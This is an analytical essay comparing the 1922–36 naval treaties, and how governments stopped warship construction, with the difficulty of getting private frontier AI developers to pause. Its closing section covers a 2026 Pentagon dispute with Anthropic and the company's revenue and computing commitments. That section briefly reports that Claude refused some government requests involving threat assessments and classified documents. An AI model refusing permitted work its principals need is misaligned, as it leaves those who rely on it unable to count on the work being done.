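# State-owned warships and privately built AI: what a government must control before it can promise restraint

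## What a government must control before it can promise restraint

Between 1922 and 1936, the main naval powers signed three treaties that limited the warships they could build and own. A government that signed one was mostly making a promise about its own conduct, because only governments bought battleships. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are private firms with their own customers and investors. A government that promised a rival it would hold AI back would be making a promise about the conduct of those firms. The promise would be a binding commitment only if the government legally owed it to another state and had the means to carry it out. The naval treaties help show how much the second condition requires.

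### The three naval treaties

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect when they deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923. Its strictest limits fell on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Each country received a treaty quota, a ceiling on the total tonnage it could own in a class of warship. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official text in the UK Treaty Series, sets the American and British capital-ship quotas at the same level, Japan's at three-fifths of that level, and France's and Italy's at one-third each. People mostly remember the treaty for the 5:5:3 ratio of the American, British and Japanese quotas.

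No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building a new one until late 1931. The quotas set the fleets' eventual size, so Britain at first kept 580,450 tons, well above its ceiling. Still, the three largest navies agreed to scrap or cancel many ships. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) counts 66 capital ships. Aircraft carriers had quotas too. Countries could build any number of smaller warships, as long as each was no more than 10,000 tons and its guns no larger than 8 inches. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a party that wanted to leave then had to give two years' notice.

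The same five powers signed a second treaty in London on 22 April 1930. They agreed to lay down no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, apart from some that France and Italy already had a right to build. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted quotas for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which are listed in the transcription of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons. Any of the three could exceed its quota if it judged that warship construction by a country outside the three threatened its security. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty. The treaty entered into force on 31 December 1930, but the treaty record in UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* dates the French and Italian ratifications to 6 November 1936, eight weeks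 before the treaty expired.

| Quota, in tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers, guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | none set | none set |
| Cruisers, smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | none set | none set |
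| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | none set | none set |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | none set | none set |

Only the United States, France and the British Commonwealth signed the third treaty, in London on 25 March 1936. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936), the chairman of the American delegation, told senators he regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. The treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited the size and guns of each ship. It also required each party to tell the others about every new ship and then wait four months before laying the keel. It was to last until the end of 1942, though a party at war could suspend it. The promises therefore shrank between 1922 and 1936, while all five governments still owned their entire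 navies.

### Buyer, factory owner, lawmaker

Governments owned all of their warships, but they built only some of them in their own navy yards and contracted private yards to build the rest. Calling a battleship "state-owned" therefore conflates three positions a government might hold, each of which gives it different powers.

In July 1922 the British government asked Parliament for a law to carry out the Washington Treaty. In the Commons on 7 July, according to Hansard (1922), the official record of debates, the minister in charge of the bill divided Britain's undertakings into two groups. One group covered the limits on total tonnage and on individual ships, which he called "undertakings which we can fulfil by administrative action". This is the buyer's power, since a government can keep its navy within limits by not ordering ships, without a new law. The minister told the House that the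 Admiralty was already reducing the fleet as if every country had ratified the treaty, which took effect more than a year later.

But Britain had also agreed to a jurisdiction clause, a treaty term that binds a state to control what anyone builds on its territory, whoever the buyer is. Article V prohibited capital ships above 35,000 tons "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party. Britain could not meet this duty just by withholding orders, since a private yard that lost an Admiralty order could look for another customer. The minister admitted that the government had no power to stop a private firm from building a ship of any size. The government therefore had to legislate, and the resulting law is a clear early example of implementing legislation, domestic law that turns a state's treaty duty into a duty on private persons.

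The main clause of the Treaties of Washington Act, 1922, which the Commons considered on 10 July (Hansard, 1922), required a licence from the Admiralty to build a warship, to convert another ship into one, or to deliver either. Applicants had to submit designs, and the Admiralty could send people to inspect any shipyard. Offenders risked a fine of up to £100, two years in prison and the loss of the ship, and directors who knew of the offence were liable along with the company. But the Admiralty could refuse a licence only where the treaty required it. India passed its own version the next year and amended it in 1937 to refer to the new London treaty (CaseMine, *The Indian Naval Armament Act, 1923*, 1923). When an MP asked whether the United States had passed a similar bill, the minister said he did not think so.

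Owning the factory is a third position, and the Washington promises depended on it less than one might expect. A government can stop work at its own yard by instructing the manager, without settling a contract or passing a law. To stop work at a private yard, it would have to cancel an order or pass a law.

For AI, the buyer's power looks like the weakest of the three. A government that cancels its own AI contracts stops the work only if nobody else will pay for it.

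### Ability, will and proof

At the start of the Second World War, the German and British governments both wanted to spare cities from bombing. That restraint collapsed after August 1940, when German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated against Berlin. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* uses this case to show that a state can want a limit and still be unable to comply with it, even within its own armed forces. The paper treats the ability to verify that others comply as a third condition. A government that promises restraint needs the will to stop the act, the ability to stop it, and some way of proving that it has.

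Owning a fleet mainly affects a government's ability to limit it. Accounts differ on why governments were willing to do so in 1922. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty ratified decisions that governments had already made. Since 1919 Britain had planned its budgets on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, the US Congress wanted to cut spending, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had privately concluded that his country could not afford the sixteen large warships in its plans. Maurer and Maurer describe the same financial problems (the British economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921) but give much more weight to American pressure. President Harding was ready to threaten a building race, and British and Japanese leaders thought they would lose one.

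Costlow's version seems too strong given his own evidence. He reports that the Japanese navy regarded 70 percent of the American tonnage as an absolute minimum, then accepted 60 percent to save the conference. That is hard to describe as ratifying an earlier decision. Still, in both accounts, restraint came from budgets and politics. State ownership explains why governments could carry out the bargain once they wanted it.

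Lamberth and Scharre also argue from the history that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds, and that states comply because they fear others will respond in kind. Much of their evidence concerns conduct in war, where a government commands its own forces. They cite one peacetime example that involves trade, the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits missile exports. But the British law of 1922 allowed the Admiralty to refuse a licence only on the ground of a treaty obligation, so without the treaty it could not have refused one to a private yard. A legal duty between states may therefore matter less for its effect on the rival than for the power it gives a government over its own firms.

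The Washington Treaty gave the naval powers little proof of one another's compliance. They had to tell one another when they authorized a replacement ship, when they laid its keel and how large it was, but the treaty's articles gave nobody a right to inspect a foreign yard. The inspectors whom Britain empowered in 1922 worked for the Admiralty. A battleship on a slipway is still hard to hide, even if nobody can tell its exact displacement by looking at it.

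AI gives inspectors less to observe. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurement. Under one US–Soviet treaty, inspectors used neutron signatures to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz write that nothing comparable can detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does so. Proving that a company has not trained a model at all may be easier than proving how a model will behave, and Lamberth and Scharre list inspections and restrictions on computing hardware among the possible methods. Both problems remain even if the state owns the company.

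### The claim that private development makes AI harder to limit

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, take their version of this claim from a 2023 essay by former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison. The argument is that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while AI is being driven by private companies that are competing to lead the field and may undervalue the national interest. Lamberth and Scharre also list development by private industry and research organizations among the features that distinguish AI from some military technologies.

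As a description this is fair. As an explanation of why limits will be hard, it assumes a good deal.

A government that leads a weapons program does not necessarily control everyone who could build the weapon. In 1922 Britain had the world's joint-largest quota of capital ships but no power over its private yards. The government then sought that power in a short bill, which had its second reading in the Commons on a Friday and reached its detailed stage the following Monday, with little opposition to the principle. So a legislature can deal with private ownership. But the comparison makes the AI case look easier than it is. The yards sold their warships to navies, and the law covered only one product. A limit on training frontier models would fall on the main business of the companies that build them, and they would probably fight it.

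The claim also assumes that governments want restraint more than companies do. But in Fujimoto and Benz's own history of nuclear weapons, two governments with full control of their programs spent long periods building larger and larger arsenals, and turned to arms control once the competition had made both sides less secure. A government that sees AI as a source of national power might push its developers to go faster.

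Private development is only one of the three differences that Fujimoto and Benz report. AI is also digital, whereas nuclear weapons need heavy physical infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Those two differences would still cause problems for a government that had nationalized every AI developer in its territory.

### Seven questions to put to a promise

The naval treaties and the claim about AI suggest a procedure. Somebody who has to judge a government's promise of restraint can ask:

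1. Can the government stop the work by its own decision? A navy could cancel a battleship it had ordered. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, belongs to the company that pays for it, and the government needs a contract, a law or an ownership right that reaches the people in charge.
2. What happens if the legislature does nothing? Inaction can help a promise or wreck it. A warship gets no money unless somebody votes it, whereas a private firm stays free to build until somebody passes a law.
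3. Can the government stop its firms from serving foreign customers? The Washington Treaty had separate clauses on ships for other countries' navies. The usual modern instrument is export control, a legal power to forbid or license the supply of goods, software or services to foreign countries or foreign nationals.
4. Can it reach work moved abroad? In the debate of 7 July 1922 one MP, Captain Elliot, imagined German engineers setting up yards in Spain, which had not signed, and building oversized warships there for a South American republic. No British licence would have applied.
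5. Can shareholders obstruct the restraint or make it costly? Navies have none. AI developers do, some of them foreign, and an equity stake (a share of ownership, with or without votes) may give its holder a say in the decision or a claim for compensation afterwards.
6. Does supervision of the makers suffice, or must the state own them? The British law relied on licences and inspectors. Elliot hoped it would be a first step towards ending private arms manufacture, and another MP, Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy, complained that it left the makers of artillery and poison gas alone and wanted the whole private trade prohibited.
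7. Will the government keep its word? It may hold every power that the other questions ask about and still prefer to build. Japan owned its entire fleet when it walked out of the London conference in 1936.

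## Stopping the work: the battleships cancelled in 1921–22

On 12 November 1921, the first day of the Washington conference, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap fifteen unfinished American capital ships as part of a plan to shrink the largest navies. Six were battlecruisers and nine were battleships, two of them already afloat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The US Navy finished four of the fifteen and destroyed the other eleven. It stopped the work in a day but took almost three years to get rid of the ships.

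### Who was building capital ships

The US Navy had divided its orders between its own yards and three private companies. Hall's *Professional Notes*, a digest of naval news, reprinted the Navy Department's progress figures for the end of February 1922, three weeks after work stopped on most of the ships.

| Ship | Builder | Percent complete | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Navy yards** | | | |
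| South Dakota | New York Navy Yard | 38.5 | Scrapped |
| Indiana | New York Navy Yard | 34.7 | Scrapped |
| North Carolina | Norfolk Navy Yard | 36.7 | Scrapped |
| Montana | Mare Island Navy Yard | 27.6 | Scrapped |
| Constitution | Philadelphia Navy Yard | 13.4 | Scrapped |
| United States | Philadelphia Navy Yard | 12.1 | Scrapped |
| **Private yards** | | | |
| Colorado | New York Shipbuilding | 89.6 | Finished as a battleship |
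| Washington | New York Shipbuilding | 75.9 | Sunk as a target |
| Saratoga | New York Shipbuilding | 35.4 | Finished as an aircraft carrier |
| West Virginia | Newport News | 74.0 | Finished as a battleship |
| Iowa | Newport News | 31.8 | Scrapped |
| Constellation | Newport News | 22.7 | Scrapped |
| Ranger | Newport News | 4.0 | Scrapped |
| Lexington | Bethlehem | 33.8 | Finished as an aircraft carrier |
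| Massachusetts | Bethlehem | 11.0 | Scrapped |

All four survivors came from private yards, and every capital ship under construction in a navy yard was scrapped. Ownership probably doesn't explain this, because the survivors were among the ships of their type closest to completion. But state ownership clearly didn't protect the navy yards from losing their ships.

Britain depended on private firms even more. The state-owned royal dockyards could not build a post-war capital ship unless the Admiralty enlarged the main slipways at Portsmouth and Devonport, and in March 1922 it postponed that plan indefinitely. The four battlecruisers Britain authorized in 1921 were therefore budgeted as contract shipbuilding. At about 47,000 tons each, they would have been larger than anything under construction in the United States and 12,000 tons over the new treaty limit.

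Germany had worked in much the same way before the Allies reduced its fleet. Private yards built most of its warships, and Wilhelmshaven was the only imperial yard that could build a battlecruiser. Japan had a large state sector, and its imperial dockyards employed about 80,000 people. The American ambassador in Tokyo later reported that Japan had stopped all work on the four capital ships it was building when it signed the treaty.

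France gave up less than the others. In March 1922 its Senate voted 235 to 2 for a program that abandoned the five Normandie-class battleships. But France had started them before the war, and a British journal reprinted in *Professional Notes* (Hall, 1922) called them hopelessly out of date. The navy kept one, the Béarn, to convert into an aircraft carrier.

### The order to stop

On 8 February 1922, two days after the treaty was signed, Navy Secretary Edwin Denby suspended work on all fifteen American ships except Colorado, which was nearly complete. President Harding had told him to act "in anticipation of ratification", according to JFK+50's *In Anticipation of Naval Treaty Ratification* (2022), a blog post that draws on the New York Tribune's report.

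Denby used the government's power as the buyer when he told the builders to stop work on ships that Congress had authorized in 1916. No treaty yet bound the United States. The Senate consented on 29 March 1922, and Harding did not ratify until June 1923, according to a note to the official text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

New York Shipbuilding, a private company in Camden, New Jersey, had laid Washington's keel in June 1919 and launched the ship in September 1921. All construction stopped on the day of the order, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*.

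South Dakota and Iowa shared a design, so they make a good test of whether it mattered who owned the yard. The navy was building South Dakota at its own yard in Brooklyn, while Newport News Shipbuilding, a private company, was building Iowa in Virginia. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *South Dakota (Battleship No. 49)* and the Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships record that the navy suspended both on 8 February. Owning the Brooklyn yard therefore did not let the government stop any sooner.

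A suspension is also easy to reverse. The treaty allowed the United States to complete Colorado and one more ship of the same class, to balance Japan's new battleship Mutsu. In March the Navy Department chose West Virginia over Washington and ordered Newport News to resume work, less than six weeks after the suspension. A naval board had found West Virginia 80 percent finished and Washington 69 percent. The department's progress table from the same month showed Washington slightly ahead, so such figures are best read as estimates.

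The president could stop work on the warships on his own authority, but he seems to have needed Congress to put them to another use. The treaty let each country convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but for the American navy this depended on a bill that Congressman Frederick Hicks had introduced. A supporter writing in the magazine *U.S. Air Service* estimated that conversion would save $20 million. Lexington and Saratoga entered service as carriers in 1927 (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022).

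### Paying for a stopped ship

The navy no longer had to pay for new work, but it still owed the yards money. The unfinished hulls blocked their slipways for more than eighteen months. All six ships of the South Dakota class stayed there until October or November 1923, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Iowa (BB-53)*.

*Navy Program to Be Held Up*, a newspaper report from before the treaty took effect, says the department was liable to private yards for demurrage, a charge for the space a ship occupied, and for storing the materials. Contractors could also bring claims over broken contracts. The navy lost the use of slipways in its own yards too, but it owed no outside firm for the space. That looks like the clearest advantage of owning the yard, though it affects the cost of stopping more than the power to stop.

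The navy was paying partly so that it could resume construction. Other countries had not yet ratified the treaty, and the navy intended to hold the suspended program until it knew whether the treaty would take effect. It ordered a survey to make sure that stripping the ships did them no permanent damage. But it was already handing more than sixty of their heavy guns to the War Department for coastal defenses, which would have made it harder to start again.

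The next step was to settle with each contractor. The navy had a precedent from 1869, when it suspended work on private contracts on the advice of a board of officers and the secretary of the navy then agreed terms with a contractor. When a disagreement over that settlement reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the justices thought little in the facts or the law was open to dispute.

A government can save money by keeping a promise not to build something it would otherwise have bought. By its own figures, the navy had already spent $154 million on the eleven unfinished ships that it gave up, and completing them would have brought the total to $462 million. It therefore avoided about $308 million of further spending. That was roughly twelve times the $25 million it expected to spend on destroying the treaty ships, including money it still owed for cancelled construction contracts.

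The same was true in Britain. If the four battlecruisers had gone ahead, contract shipbuilding would have cost £10,557,800 in the financial year 1922–23. The Admiralty asked for £300,000 instead. The Engineer, a trade journal, called this the largest single saving to come directly from the Washington conference, in a passage Hall reprinted.

Contracts could also work against restraint, because a contractor with a large enough claim can make it cheaper for the government to continue. The Admiralty was also cutting its spending on naval works, but it carried on with some projects because finishing them would cost less than settling the contracts.

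### Disposing of the hull

The navy formally cancelled Washington and Iowa on 17 August 1923, the day the treaty took effect. MaritimeQuest's *Washington BB-47* gives this date for Washington, and the Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships for Iowa. The treaty then allowed six months to make the condemned ships useless for war. The owner had to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders and wireless sets, among other things, as well as either the conning tower and side armor or the main engines.

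A government had eighteen months to finish disposing of its ships. It could sink a ship, break it up or convert it into a target, though no country could keep more than one target ship at a time. It could not sell the hull to a foreign navy, because another article prohibited such transfers.

Steel Scrap Corporation of Philadelphia bought South Dakota on the slipway on 25 October 1923 and reported that it had finished dismantling the ship on 15 November 1924. The navy sold Iowa, which was in a private yard, for scrap two weeks after South Dakota, so using a private yard delayed the sale little, if at all.

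Scrapping the ships recovered very little of the money spent on them. Time's *18th Mensiversary* lists 24 American ships, some old and some unfinished, that had cost $197.4 million and brought in $2.26 million as scrap, just over one percent of their cost. The U.S. Senate's *78th Congress Senate Document* covers thirty scrapped ships and puts their value at about $300 million.

The navy kept Washington for target practice. In November 1924 William Shearer, whom the Navy Department had once employed as an expert, went to court to stop the navy from sinking the ship. He argued that the United States had reduced its navy too far. Navy Secretary Curtis Wilbur replied that the department had spent $15.25 million on the ship before work stopped, and could recover some of that by selling materials. Tests on the ship convinced the navy that its deck armor was inadequate, and later that month the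 battleships Texas and New York sank Washington off the Virginia coast.

### Why no yard finished a battleship on its own account

When the order to stop work came, New York Shipbuilding had between a quarter and a third of the battleship Washington left to build. If spending had kept pace with progress, the rest would have cost about $5–7 million. A large company might have raised that much, but it would have had nobody to sell the ship to. The only American customer was the US Navy, which was giving up the ships it had already ordered, and the treaty restricted sales to foreign navies.

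Battleships also had no civilian use. The New York Tribune reported that the eleven doomed ships might become merchant vessels, but the final treaty did not list conversion among the permitted ways to dispose of them. Conversion would have been a poor investment anyway. The US Shipping Board, a government agency, had just offered 1,490 steel merchant ships for sale, received bids for about a hundred, and rejected them all as too low. Its chairman said there was no market even for the best ships.

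An unfinished battleship had only one buyer, so it was worth what that government would pay for it, plus the scrap. A suspension order was therefore enough to stop the work, and the government did not need to guard the slipway afterwards. A company that disobeyed would have been spending its own money on a ship it could neither sell nor run at a profit.

The argument applies less well to shipyards than to ships. German yards had 3 battleships, 4 battlecruisers, 7 light cruisers, 114 torpedo craft and 240 submarines under construction at the armistice in 1918, nearly all of them in private hands. The sudden stop threw the industry into disorder, and workers' councils took control for a time. But the yards could build merchant ships with practically the same plant, and they found work doing repairs, completing merchant ships for the Allies and breaking up the warships they had been building.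 By early 1922, according to the account in Hall, output had nearly returned to its pre-war level.

American yards could have made the same switch, but they had few orders to switch to. On 1 March 1922 only fifteen seagoing steel merchant ships were under construction or contract in the United States, two of them with New York Shipbuilding. A yard with so few orders might have been desperate for naval work, but it still had no reason to build a battleship that the navy didn't want.

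### The cost to yards and workers

Britain planned to discharge more than 10,000 men from the royal dockyards in 1922–23. In Japan, reports suggested that about 60,000 workers would lose their jobs, including men in naval and military establishments. The Japanese government hoped to employ many of the dockyard workers scrapping old warships and building smaller ones. It is hard to say how many of these losses the treaty caused. The Admiralty said it had made its dockyard cuts purely to save money.

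Owning a yard made some of these costs harder for a government to avoid. The Admiralty kept its Pembroke dockyard open because the town had little other employment, and closing the yard would have cost the government more in relief than it saved. At Devonport, the Admiralty was already building a tanker for the Anglo-Saxon Petroleum Company to keep its workers busy. It was the first ship the dockyard had laid down for an outside firm.

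Some members of the US Congress wanted navy yards to bid for repairs to government-owned merchant ships, partly to employ men whom the treaty would leave idle. The American Marine Association objected that a navy yard could underbid any private company because public money would cover its losses. Protecting navy yard workers could thus take work from private yards.

The British government offered private firms less help at this stage. According to Hall, it told Parliament in April 1922 that it had paid no subsidy to any armament firm since the armistice. Vickers, a large arms company, was meanwhile backing a plan for an airship service to India and Australia, on the condition that the governments involved guaranteed the interest on the capital. The main prospect of large naval work was the two replacement battleships the treaty allowed Britain. An American newspaper put their cost at about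 $40 million each, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*.

Britain would need builders for its next capital ships when the pause ended in 1931. The Admiralty left the slipways at Portsmouth and Devonport as they were, which made it more dependent on private yards just as it cut the money it would spend with them. It did protect its capacity for research. An official economy report had recommended a drastic cut in naval research, but the Admiralty refused because it hoped better technique would make up for having fewer ships.

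New York Shipbuilding struggled even though it kept some work. It delivered Colorado in 1923 and later converted Saratoga, a job that New York Ship's history *Between the Wars* counts among the yard's best-known work. Its owners sold the company to American Brown Boveri in 1925. But the yard stayed open, and as the Second World War approached, the navy invested $25 million to expand it, according to the Naval Marine Archive's *New York Shipbuilding, Camden, NJ*.

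## Who pays for frontier AI and who buys it

The US Navy could stop the battleship Washington with one order because nobody else would pay to finish the ship. In February 2026 the US government moved to stop buying from a frontier AI developer, when President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from the federal supply chain. Anthropic's revenue still rose. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that it reached $17 billion in the third quarter, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, which was more than double the first.

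The government wanted different contract terms and never asked Anthropic to stop training models. The episode therefore did not test whether a government could get a company to pause training, but it does show how much a government can get by refusing to buy.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract that July. In September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account in a court petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

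Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. Pentagon officials said commanders could not be sure that Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it, though they did not accuse the company of secretly tampering with the model. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. The officials' concern seems fair for a military buyer, whatever one thinks of the remedy.

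On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Trump had also told other federal agencies to stop using Claude, but a court in California blocked that wider ban. Thubron reported in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that other agencies could still buy the model.

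Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court struck down the designation under one of them, which covers only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this statute also covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the company means no harm. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

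On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

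Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon's money was small relative to its revenue. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million in one year, the payment would have equaled about 4 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million every 26 hours. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

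This somewhat understates the government's influence. Military contractors have to certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the department, and National Law Review expects some to drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose material revenue and that the government's attitude could deter commercial customers too. Its revenue might have grown even faster without the ban. Still, losing the Pentagon's business did not make Anthropic give up two clauses of a usage policy, and pausing training would cost it far more than giving up those clauses.

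### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, mostly from customers who pay based on usage. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of the nine-month total, and none accounted for more than a tenth.

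Many of the customers are also foreign. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), but Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the country.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company has also raised $141 billion in private money and still has $131 billion on hand. One funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and Anthropic named the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as investors.

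Some of the funding comes from suppliers and depends on what Anthropic buys. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. These arrangements let Anthropic order capacity sooner than it otherwise could and give its suppliers a reason to want it to keep growing.

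In November 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI developer to sell shares to the public. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, including some that belonged to its founders, and the $81.3 billion offering was the largest stock-market debut on record. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, once the banks had taken up their option on extra shares. That is nearly 600 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Of the proceeds, $12.5 billion replaced financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised.

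Its rivals don't live on government orders either:

- OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from leaked audited accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats as reported rather than filed. OpenAI has since told investors that its annualized revenue has reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). That figure is unaudited.
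- Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising businesses. Google also planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported.
- xAI belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

SpaceX, which owns xAI, may be the exception. It told its investors that good relations with US government agencies are critical to its business, so a government that buys few AI models from xAI might still have leverage over SpaceX.

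### What Anthropic has agreed to pay for

Between late September and late November 2026, reported figures for Anthropic's computing commitments ranged from $417 billion to about $900 billion. They differed mostly because news reports counted different things.

The $417 billion covers long-term agreements for 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated computing capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) adds $125–150 billion for capacity Anthropic had reserved for 2028–31. The reports differ on whether the company had signed the $417 billion of agreements by the end of 2025 or signed them early in 2026.

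CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* adds up Anthropic's expected spending with six partners, using a confidential draft of the company's prospectus. Four partners account for almost $414 billion, about 80 percent of the total: Broadcom ($161.2 billion), Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion). Anthropic must pay nearly all of that $414 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for xAI, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion for AMD.

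The New York Times reached its higher figure by adding up the contracts in the public filing of 26 October. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, say these contracts could total up to $807 billion. Their count includes deals that Anthropic can cancel and others that depend on how much capacity the supplier delivers. Some of the increase came from new business, since possible payments to SpaceX had grown to $120.5 billion.

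A later version of the prospectus listed $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) gives $895.4 billion, apparently for computing and infrastructure alone.

| Reported figure | What it counts | What to watch for |
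|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements for 3.5 gigawatts of capacity | Leaves out capacity reserved for later |
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners | About a fifth is cancellable or less firmly fixed |
| Up to $807 billion | Contracts in the October filing | Includes conditional and cancellable deals |
| $895–901 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in later filings | Leaves out $150–175 billion with no fixed price |

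For judging a pause, the headline totals matter less than how much Anthropic would owe if it stopped using the computers, and how soon it would have to pay. The September draft suggests it would owe about $414 billion. In the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $70.7 billion falls due.

### Why a pause would be expensive

The US Navy saved money when it stopped building battleships, but an AI developer that stops training still has to pay for its computers. Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and to pay the difference if it spends less. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*. A government order to stop training would not be a breach by Amazon, though a court might excuse the debt on other grounds.

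Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and its own use of Claude. If the same share held for the $70.7 billion, a six-month halt to that work would leave Anthropic with roughly $23 billion of capacity that it had paid for and had to use for something else, or less if only training were banned.

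Anthropic could probably sell some of that capacity by using the idle chips to run existing models, since it says customers want more computing power than it can supply. A pause might even improve its finances for a few months. It would become more expensive as the models aged, especially if competitors kept training and took its customers. A pause that bound every developer would remove the risk of losing customers to competitors that kept training, but every developer would still have to pay its bills.

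The bills are also set to grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. At the end of October, the company's revenue was running at $81 billion a year. It has plenty of cash and could survive a short interruption, but it signed these contracts expecting to sell much more AI than it does now.

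A long pause would also cost companies other than Anthropic money. Some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on outside lenders to buy chips and build data centers, as the company warned in its prospectus. If the pause made Anthropic's payments look doubtful, those lenders would worry too. A government considering a pause should expect objections from banks, chipmakers and cloud companies as well as from the developer.

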